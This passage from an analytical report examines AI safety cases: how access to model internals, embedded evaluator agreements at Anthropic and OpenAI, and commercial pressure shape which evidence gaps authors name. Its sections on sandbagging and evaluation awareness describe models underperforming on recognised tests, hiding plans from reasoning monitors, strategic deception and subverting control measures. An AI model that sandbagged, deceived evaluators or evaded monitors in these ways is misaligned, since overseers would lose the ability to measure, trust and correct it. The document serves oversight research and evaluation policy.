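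They propose two additions. The first, an "Understanding Basis", explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument fits together, rests on facts, and agrees with outside knowledge. It also lists "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth to be useful. Google DeepMind's comparison of AI with human employees would be a natural candidate for this list, and reviewers would have to ask whether it was close enough.

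The second addition is a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker claims to understand four things: the decision, how people have framed it, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. For each, the decision-maker must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also record what they do not understand and whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on their hypothetical robotics firm and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book about superintelligent AI. They found that the work changed the decision, the system and the safety argument along the way. The team also devised tests of personal understanding, but nobody took them, so there is no evidence yet that the tests can distinguish an executive who understands the case from one who has been well briefed. A leader could also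 understand a case perfectly and see that its evidence is weak, which would still be useful if it led them to refuse approval.

### Do these methods suit general-purpose models?

Traditional safety cases depend on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Lee and colleagues argue that modern AI often has none of these. Developers discover a model's abilities after training it, and evaluators often have no correct answer to compare its output with. A supplier may also change a model after another company has built a product on it, so the system that company assessed is no longer the one in use.

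Bloomfield and Rushby describe traditional safety engineering in eight steps. In the first five, engineers define the environment, the system's purpose, its hazards and its safety requirements, then check that the requirements deal with the hazards. These steps are hard for a general-purpose model because nobody knows all the ways people will use it. In the next two, engineers specify how the system works and verify that it works that way, which is hard for any system based on machine learning. The eighth step, writing the safety case, relies on the other seven.

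Aviation regulators avoid part of this problem by certifying aircraft, engines and propellers, and assessing software only as part of them. An AI equivalent would shift more of the work to the company using a model for a particular job. That would suit a tool for reading medical scans better than a chatbot with many purposes, or a model that could cause harm at its developer before any customer uses it. Buhl and colleagues allow a safety case to cover open-ended use by many people, but the writer must then find hazards without a fixed list of uses.

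Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods may struggle with frontier AI, and that formal verification probably will. They also say it is unclear which hazards developers should look for, and they credit the existing sketches with rigorous testing methods. They still expect other techniques to transfer. The most promising are those that don't require a full specification, such as hazard logs, named risk owners and records of design decisions, which developers could adopt now. Aircraft makers, however, get much of their confidence from knowing in detail how each part works, and developers can't yet get that knowledge from better records.

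## Does access to model internals decide which gaps look solvable?

The developer of a frontier model has access to its internals, including its weights, activations and training data, though nobody fully understands how the model works. Most other people who write safety case sketches see little more than the model's outputs. This difference in access might explain why authors disagree about which missing evidence research could supply. They may treat a premise as a research target when they have the means to study it, and otherwise assume it or leave it out.

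If access to model internals decides which gaps look solvable, we would expect developers to propose the most research on training and activations. AISI, which tests models that developers provide, would favour experiments on behaviour and mathematical work that needs no model. Evaluators with partial access would propose research on whatever a developer has let them see. Outsiders who work from published papers would mostly assume premises about a model's inner workings or put them out of scope.

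Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and study how it works. Outsiders can do general research on hidden abilities this way without asking permission, but they can't find out whether a particular closed model has any. The hypothesis that access to internals decides which gaps look solvable should therefore work best for premises about a particular model.

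### What each group could see

AISI depends on what developers hand over. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK institutes, and that outside assessors of its o3 model had received launch candidates and early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. By December 2026, AISI was testing two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Anthropic also works with AISI on the safety and security of its models, according to *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from the company to a House of Commons committee.

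Evaluators can study a model's behaviour with a working copy, but the copy doesn't show them how the developer trained the model or how staff use it. Until recently, most outside evaluators had only a working copy. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

METR's access grew in stages. It saw unpublished evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic supplied for a previous review: five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal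 review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In August 2026, METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices for eleven weeks. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Claude.

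Anthropic made this kind of access more formal in October with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, and encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

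A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the agreements' terms.

| Assessor | What it can examine | What it wants to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Whether models work against their developer's intentions, and whether anyone would notice |
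| Goodfire | Model internals, using its own interpretability software | How OpenAI can monitor and correct its training runs |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Which misaligned behaviour OpenAI's tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

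Goodfire, an interpretability company, writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are more like an outside inspection. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

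Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has only six weeks for its assessment pilot with OpenAI, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees tell assessors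 what the assessors are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects the access to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

All these agreements came too late to influence the sketches. Most of the 2024 authors wrote before outsiders had anything like this access, so their work shows what people propose without it.

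### Is the model doing its best?

Most of the sketches rely at some point on a model's test scores, so they need the premise that the model is not sandbagging. Evaluators can check this in different ways, depending on what they can see:

- The model's answers may show odd patterns, such as failure on easy tasks by a model that solves harder ones.
- Its raw written reasoning may contain a plan to do badly.
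- Fine-tuning on good solutions may make its score jump.
- Its activations may differ from those of a model that is doing its best, although researchers need reliable examples of both before they can tell.
- Records of its everyday work may show abilities that are missing from its test results.

The last check is easy to overlook because it needs no interpretability. Suppose a model solves 60% of a company's real programming tasks, but only 10% of similar tasks when it recognises them as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its overall score is 20%. An outside evaluator sees only the 20%. Someone with the company's work records can compare the two figures and see that something is wrong without examining a single activation. (The numbers are invented.)

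Six documents treat the premise as follows.

| Document | What its authors could see | Treatment of sandbagging | Does it fit the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, *Safety Cases* | Mostly public information, judging by their affiliations | Research target | No |
| Balesni and colleagues | Varied; many worked for outside evaluators | Research target | Partly |
| Cyber template | Varied; AISI tests models, GovAI studies policy | Partly supported, by an existing method; given less weight because the case is about misuse | Unclear |
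| Google DeepMind's scheming case | Everything | Assumption | No |
| Bowman and colleagues, Anthropic's pilot report | Everything | Partly supported, mostly by indirect evidence | Partly |
| *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* | Published documents | An objection for the developer to answer | Yes |

Access to model internals most clearly fails to predict which gaps look solvable in two opposite cases. Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at universities, called for research into when fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability. Google DeepMind's researchers could have fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro or examined its activations. They acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging but didn't rule this out.

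Anthropic's pilot fits a little better. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. A model without such goals has less reason to hide what it can do, which gives some support to the finding about its abilities. However, Anthropic's evidence about goals comes largely from behaviour, which a deceptive model could fake, so the two findings share a weakness. Anthropic could have looked for other evidence in the model's activations, but it reached its conclusion without using interpretability.

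The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case behaved as the hypothesis predicts. They objected that the tests measure behaviour on specific tasks while the claim is about abilities inside the model, asked for a clearer treatment of sandbagging, and left the work on both to the developer. But reviewers are meant to find faults in an argument, so they might have done the same with full access to the model.

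A document's treatment of sandbagging is more closely related to whether its author had to reach a verdict on a real model than to whether the author had access to model internals. An author describing a hypothetical system can leave a question open and propose research, but one assessing a model already in use has to reach a conclusion from the available evidence. Premises that nobody has settled therefore tend to become assumptions or claims with partial support.

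The effects of access and document type are hard to separate because developers wrote nearly all the cases about real frontier models. Roger Grosse's sketches help because Grosse worked at Anthropic but wrote about hypothetical models. They list many open problems, as do the sketches by people outside the developers, which suggests that document type matters more than access. This conclusion is tentative because there are few documents and some share authors.

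### Models that recognise tests

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from real work. Apollo gives this ability, called evaluation awareness, as one of three reasons tests of a final checkpoint are not enough. The others are that serious risks can arise inside an AI company long before release, and that safety also depends on procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use.

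Evidence of evaluation awareness is growing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of tests and oversight affects its behaviour. That work also found that during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over what the user asked for. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

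If the model in the invented example recognised 95% of the tests instead of 80%, its score would fall from 20% to 12.5%, although it could still do 60% of the real work. A developer making an inability argument might take the lower score as support for it.

Access made a difference to this research because only the developer of a closed model can supply checkpoints, the copies from different stages of training that researchers need to learn how the model changes during reinforcement learning. Apollo can now study this more directly, since its agreement covers training data and records of changes to the training as well as checkpoints.

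The raw reasoning that METR and Transluce have negotiated to read may become less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. If a model can leave a plan out of its reasoning, an assessor who reads all of it may still miss the plan. Records of what the model did would then be more useful, as would methods that work on activations.

### Researchers who named gaps before they had access

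Apollo's history is one of the strongest pieces of evidence against the hypothesis. Two years after Balesni and colleagues published their 2024 report, Apollo agreed to assess four claims at OpenAI:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert the measures meant to align or control them.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
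4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The 2024 report had already raised versions of the first, second and fourth questions. Apollo therefore called for this research before it had the means to do it inside a developer. It then argued for the access it needed, and the research target helped to create that access.

The forum discussion of Grosse's interpretability sketch is another counterexample. Grosse worked at Anthropic, which could examine Claude's activations, but proposed no research on whether a model could alter its own activations to evade monitoring. A commenter on the public forum suggested the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, though only Anthropic could have run it on Claude.

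Researchers elsewhere also ask for work on internals. In AISI's debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues expect to need new methods of this kind to counter exploration hacking. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), who write from outside the developers, want companies to report interpretability results as evidence about a model's motives, and they ask for tests of covert reasoning. This is a weaker counterexample because they don't propose a way to produce the evidence, and because some of their recommendations follow assessments that Anthropic had already published.

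Developers often rely on behavioural evidence even though they can examine their models' internals. Google DeepMind did so in its scheming case. OpenAI's training guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests, but not for evidence from activations. One plausible reason is that a developer can record every activation in its model and still have no reliable way to identify an intention to deceive. People who work with interpretability methods every day may also be more aware of their limits, and so less willing to base a safety case on them.

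On this evidence, access to model internals explains little about which premises authors call solvable. It explains more about who can gather the missing evidence about a closed model. Clymer and colleagues could propose research on sandbagging from a university, but they couldn't have found out whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had sandbagged.

Access also affects which faults reviewers find. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found undefined terms and premises without evidence, but they couldn't tell whether some missing documents existed. METR (2026) had non-public material when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". That would be hard to notice without the survey responses.

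But greater access doesn't always supply the decisive evidence. METR thought the February report's evidence was inadequate. It accepted the report's conclusion partly because of evidence that didn't require access to the model's internals, namely METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

### Studying a premise and verifying a claim

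An assessor with deep access can study a premise, but readers of the report may still be unable to verify what the assessor found. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the omissions are. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

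The redactions led to a dispute with Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White refused on 4 December 2026, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the evidence, but did not prevent the company from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

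The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had similarly recommended in April that a developer withholding evidence say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that companies send evidence about malicious employees to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing it could help those employees.

Readers can still benefit when an assessor has access that they lack. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer's claim is true. If an assessor who can examine anything endorses 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, an endorsement should raise the reader's confidence to about 92%. If the assessor sees only what the company selects, and so endorses 95% of true claims but 60% of false ones, an endorsement should raise it to only about 79%. In practice,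 readers have no long record from which to estimate these percentages, so they have to judge the assessor's competence, independence and terms of access.

Access terms that let assessors explain the limits of their assessments are valuable even when much of the evidence stays secret. If Apollo reports that OpenAI refused to confirm an important statement by an employee, readers can treat the related conclusion with more caution. If Apollo had to keep the refusal secret, readers might be too confident in that conclusion.

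A claim must also be clear enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra adds that it's hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. Training records could help with that problem, but they can't make a vague claim checkable.

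Apollo's four claims at OpenAI are more specific. One confirmed attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third claim. Finding no attempt would be weaker evidence, because the monitoring might not cover enough or work well enough to catch one. Apollo can examine the monitoring systems to judge this, but readers will have to rely largely on Apollo's account.

Access to a private version of the August report and extensive internal data also allowed METR to challenge Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

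Under its agreement, Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its public report will therefore cover only released models, even though a misaligned model could sabotage research or influence its successors before release. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

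## Do commercial interest and institutional mission explain the differences?

Developers earn money from the models they assess, and every organisation in this field has a mission that leads it to focus on some dangers more than others. Either could explain why authors name different gaps. Commercial interest seems to affect which evidence developers publish and what they promise to do if an argument fails, but there is much less sign that it affects which gaps they name. Mission helps to predict which hazard an organisation writes about and what kind of research it asks for, but is little help in predicting how authors treat a given premise.

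### What commercial influence would look like

Commercial interest could distort a safety case in three ways, and each would leave a different trace in the text.

- **Choosing arguments that permit release.** The author sets the standard after seeing the evidence, or moves to a new argument when the old one fails. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, called one version the "apologetic safety case". It takes the form "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...", and it spares the company an expensive redesign.
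- **Keeping evidence confidential.** The redactions fall on information that competitors would want, and a reader can't tell whether a premise has support.
- **Leaving out the company's own failings or competitive pressure.** The author lists ways the model and the tests could fail, but no way in which managers might delay, cut corners or overrule their staff.

None of these signs proves a motive, because an honest author with weak evidence might write the same words. If authors who have nothing to sell show the same signs as often as developers do, commercial interest is a poor explanation for them.

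### The Nimrod safety case

Other industries provide evidence that such distortions occur. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod aircraft, wrote most of the aircraft's safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers who operated the aircraft had no part in the work, and few knew the safety case existed.

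BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Haddon Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the inquiry's summary. The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both. BAE gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

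BAE's conduct fits the commercial explanation well, but the other failures fit it less well. The ministry's project team had no aircraft to sell, though it was under pressure to cut costs, and it still accepted a very bad safety case. It signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of BAE's reports. People in all three organisations assumed that an aircraft which had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

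Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the regulator and the armed services, not industry, to write them. Anthropic's risk reports have a similar name, but the company writes them itself.

### Leveson on confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself makes this kind of failure more likely. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that people can always find a way to argue that something is safe, whether or not it is. People notice and interpret evidence in ways that support their goals, so an engineer who sets out to show that a system is safe will concentrate on the evidence of safety. This confirmation bias can occur without dishonesty or a profit motive, although a profit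 motive would probably make it worse.

Leveson (2014) would prefer regulators to prescribe a process because, she argues, a company that has to follow one can't select what the regulator sees. She was writing in *NYTimes*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers that took its title from a newspaper article. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin (2014) of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf.

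Some of Leveson's other claims are less well supported. The slides say the Nimrod inquiry blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave also blamed old design flaws, missed warnings and years of reorganisation, and he calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) also says that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement".

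Even people who favour safety cases support the point about bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all of York, reject some objections to safety cases but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms resemble the main problems Haddon-Cave found.

A prescribed process is hard to apply to frontier AI because nobody knows which tests to prescribe. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required itself to make "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough from its danger thresholds. It explained that its most accurate tests changed often, and that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. This is a sensible reason, but the change let Anthropic choose its own evidence, which Leveson warns about.

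### Do developers choose arguments that permit release?

Google's reply to the finding of strategic deception in Gemini 3 Pro has the form of Kelly's apologetic safety case, since it excuses the behaviour by saying the model isn't capable enough to do severe harm. Such a reply may still be correct, depending on how well the evidence supports that claim. Outside reviewers later found only weak support for the same claim about an earlier model.

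None of the developers' cases about a real model concludes that the company should withdraw it. This is weak evidence of bias, because a company that reached that conclusion might never release the model or publish the case. Readers would need to see the failed drafts to judge whether the companies were biased.

Whether a developer sets its standard before or after gathering its evidence would be more revealing. Google's scheming tests, Anthropic's pilot report and OpenAI's training guidelines all lack a risk limit set in advance, but the cyber template and the debate sketch don't settle how much risk is acceptable either. The limit is therefore missing whether or not the authors have a product. Its absence matters more in a developer's document, because only the developer can release a model on the strength of its argument.

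### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic's safety policy shows what one company was willing to promise about safety arguments over three years. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Later versions refer more directly to safety arguments, but the strongest of those commitments did not last.

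| Version | Date | What Anthropic committed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready in time |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the danger thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Once a model can do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, write an affirmative case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals "to acceptable levels" |
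| 3.0 | February 2026 | Publish regular risk reports; recommend, without promising to do so unilaterally, that developers make a "strong argument" against catastrophic sabotage |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Keep that arrangement, and disclose each redaction in the public reports |

The biggest change is between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which required the company to explain how it had made the risk acceptable, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which requires it to describe the risk and say whether it thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on sabotage but doesn't guarantee that it will. The company can now report a gap in its argument and continue, whereas under the older policy a gap meant it had failed to meet a requirement.

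The timing also fits a commercial explanation. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that would require the affirmative case, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the requirement.

Anthropic gives a different reason, which it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument could be true and also convenient for the company. The rewrite also made the policy stricter in some ways. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months, even if no model has crossed a threshold.

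Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also contains conditional promises. One applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development if necessary. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so competition affects whether the company has to make the argument.

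Another rule covers what Anthropic calls marginal risk. If the company decided that AI like its own posed a high risk across the industry, but continued partly because its own models added little to that risk, it would have to publish an analysis of its competitors and describe its efforts to warn the public. If that reasoning played a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, would both have to approve the report.

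### Would a company wait for a strong case?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that companies had less than a 20% chance of producing "high-assurance" safety cases if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive work. By "high-assurance" he means auditable arguments that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, with an illustrative limit of 0.25% total risk over the company's lifetime.

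His reasons are mainly technical. A company would probably have to protect its models against the most capable state hackers. He thinks no company could do this in four years without a crippling loss of productivity. It would also have to rule out scheming. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, which he considers perhaps 15% likely, he would put the chance of scheming at about 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% would take further evidence favouring safety by about 13 to 1. Control measures might supply some of it, but he sees a 40% chance that a company could not achieve even a tenfold improvement and remain competitive.

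These figures are personal guesses, and Greenblatt says estimates of scheming depend heavily on prior beliefs. But they show how a company could name every gap honestly and still have no realistic way to close them before its competitors moved on.

He doesn't expect companies to pause on their own until they can make such a case. In many scenarios he wouldn't want the more responsible companies to pause, because they could use their models to reduce the risk from less careful rivals. He also worries that researchers are building tests whose good results would support a safety case but whose bad results would change nobody's decision. That is a serious problem for research meant to inform release decisions.

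A year later, Anthropic gave much the same reason for abandoning its unconditional promise, which supports Greenblatt's forecast. OpenAI's reported pause in training during 2026 is weak evidence against it, since he expected short delays and doubted only that companies would stop for years.

The York reply concerns a different article by Greenblatt, in which he recommends risk reports over safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad effects on reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so his complaint applies to the versions that AI researchers have written. This is a fair answer about the format, but it doesn't address his forecast, because a safety case that covers a model's whole life would take a company more time, and its competitors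 would still not wait.

### Confidential evidence

Confidentiality is the easiest of the three mechanisms to confirm, because developers openly acknowledge it. Anthropic lists trade secrets and training methods among its reasons for redacting a risk report, along with legal duties, public safety and personal privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that these reasons will often be very general.

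Readers may not be able to tell from a brief explanation whether a redaction protects commercial interests or safety. Details of a training method could help a rival sell a better product, or help a reckless developer build a dangerous model. Anthropic gave an explanation of this kind when it removed much of METR's evidence about how fast the company's research was accelerating.

The rules on who sees the complete text also give the company considerable discretion. Outside review is compulsory only if a model can automate AI research, by Anthropic's own definition, and the redactions prevent a public reader from meaningfully judging the conclusion. The company's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the redactions are that extensive, although the trust can also request a review in other cases. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share the full text with at least 200 employees;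 previously, it shared the text with all staff who had regular clearance.

Commercial secrecy affects the comparison between authors because, although developers can still name gaps, readers may be unable to see whether they have filled them. A premise that looks like an assumption in the public version might have good evidence behind it, or none. AISI also withholds material, but mostly for security reasons, and its sketches of hypothetical systems have few results to withhold.

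### The company's own failings

The evidence for the third mechanism is weaker. When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it published a list of its shortcomings. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

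This admission was useful, and the missing techniques concerned a premise that matters in almost every inability argument. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work. A sceptic could reasonably object that Anthropic had extended a deadline it had failed to meet.

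Anthropic also mentions its own leaders as a possible danger. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends controls strong enough to keep employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from bypassing the rules on use. This is more than most outside authors ask for, but it is one of the industry recommendations that Anthropic won't promise to follow alone.

Google DeepMind also named commercial pressure, acknowledging that companies might oversee AI less closely than they oversee people, partly for economic reasons. By contrast, the misuse example by Clymer and colleagues, none of whom worked for a developer, mostly assumes that the company follows its own procedures. This assumption is no more common in developers' documents, which suggests that commercial interest does not explain it.

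Developers are more distinctive in how they treat competition. Goemans and colleagues treat a company's incentive not to withdraw a product as a reason to doubt the safety case, whereas Anthropic treats competition mainly as a reason it can't promise to wait for a safety case.

### Evidence against a commercial explanation

Grosse published three sketches on Anthropic's own blog and wrote that none fully succeeded, which suggests that the company does not publish only favourable arguments. However, the sketches concerned future models, so the admission did Anthropic little harm. Stronger evidence is that the company also published reviews of its pilot report that criticised the report's reasoning about a model already in use.

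Anthropic has since added some protection for critics to its policy. Outside reviewers may publish their concerns, including concerns about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. METR used this kind of freedom when it said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic also bars organisations with a financial stake in the company from acting as reviewers.

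Nonprofits and institutes are also subject to commercial influence, because many of them need developers' models and data to do their work. An evaluator that criticises a company too harshly might lose its access. If evaluators soften their criticism for this reason, comparing them with developers will understate the effect of commercial interest. Anthropic recognises the problem and says its reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

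The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case used public documents, so they had no privileged access to lose. They criticized the case more harshly than METR criticized the pilot report. That fits the idea that access makes reviewers more cautious, but METR had also seen unpublished evidence, which may have answered some of its questions.

### Does mission predict the choice of hazard?

AISI changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, which allows a rough test of whether a security remit affects which risks its staff write about. They wrote about both misuse by people and models acting against their developers before and after the change, so the new name made no visible difference. The remit might explain why none of these sketches covers discrimination or privacy, but nearly all the nonprofits' and developers' cases leave those out too.

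A concern with scheming predicts what Apollo and Redwood wrote, but not GovAI's work on the cyber template. It also does not distinguish nonprofits from companies, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic both chose scheming or sabotage for their first safety cases about real models.

The engineers' methods reflect their professional standards much more than their choice of hazards does. Hazard logs and named risk owners come from safety engineering, but Feakins and colleagues take both of their example hazards from the literature they criticise. Habli and colleagues' earlier proposal to cover privacy and equity is closer to the profession's broader idea of harm.

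An organisation's mission shows more clearly in the remedies it proposes. Apollo, which runs evaluations, asks for better evaluations, AISI asks for the kind of research it funds, and York's safety engineers recommend safety engineering. Each organisation would benefit if others accepted its advice. But people know most about the methods they use, so expertise explains the pattern just as well as self-interest does.

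### Authors who worked for more than one institution

If employers influence what authors treat as a gap, an author's premises should change when they change employers. Marie Davidsen Buhl and Joshua Clymer are the best test cases, because each signed several documents while working for different organisations.

| Author and date | Employer | Document | Outside checks on the developer | Acceptable risk |
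|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer, March 2024 | Columbia | *Safety Cases* | A "risk case" that argues against the system | A threshold, with catastrophe defined by deaths or damage |
| Clymer, May 2025 | Redwood | Misuse example | None in the argument | The developer sets a limit |
| Buhl, October 2024 | GovAI | *Safety cases for frontier AI* | Independent review, possibly by a regulator | An illustrative numerical limit |
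| Buhl, November 2024 | GovAI | Cyber template | Checks on the choice of test tasks | Out of scope |
| Buhl, May 2025 | AISI and GovAI | Debate sketch | Regular outside verification | Not precisely defined |

All of Buhl's documents call for some kind of outside check, and the numerical limit disappeared before Buhl joined AISI. The October and November documents came out within weeks of each other, while Buhl worked for GovAI. They had different purposes and different co-authors, and most of the November co-authors worked at AISI. AISI could have influenced the text through them, but Buhl's later change of employer can't explain the difference.

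Clymer's documents changed more. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues warned that red teams would miss some threats, but the 2025 argument, written with new co-authors, depended on a red team at least as good as real attackers. It also no longer included an outside critic. Clymer and colleagues wanted the later paper to offer a method that companies could use. That aim explains the greater reliance on a company's good conduct better than Clymer's move from a university to a safety nonprofit, which has no obvious connection to it.

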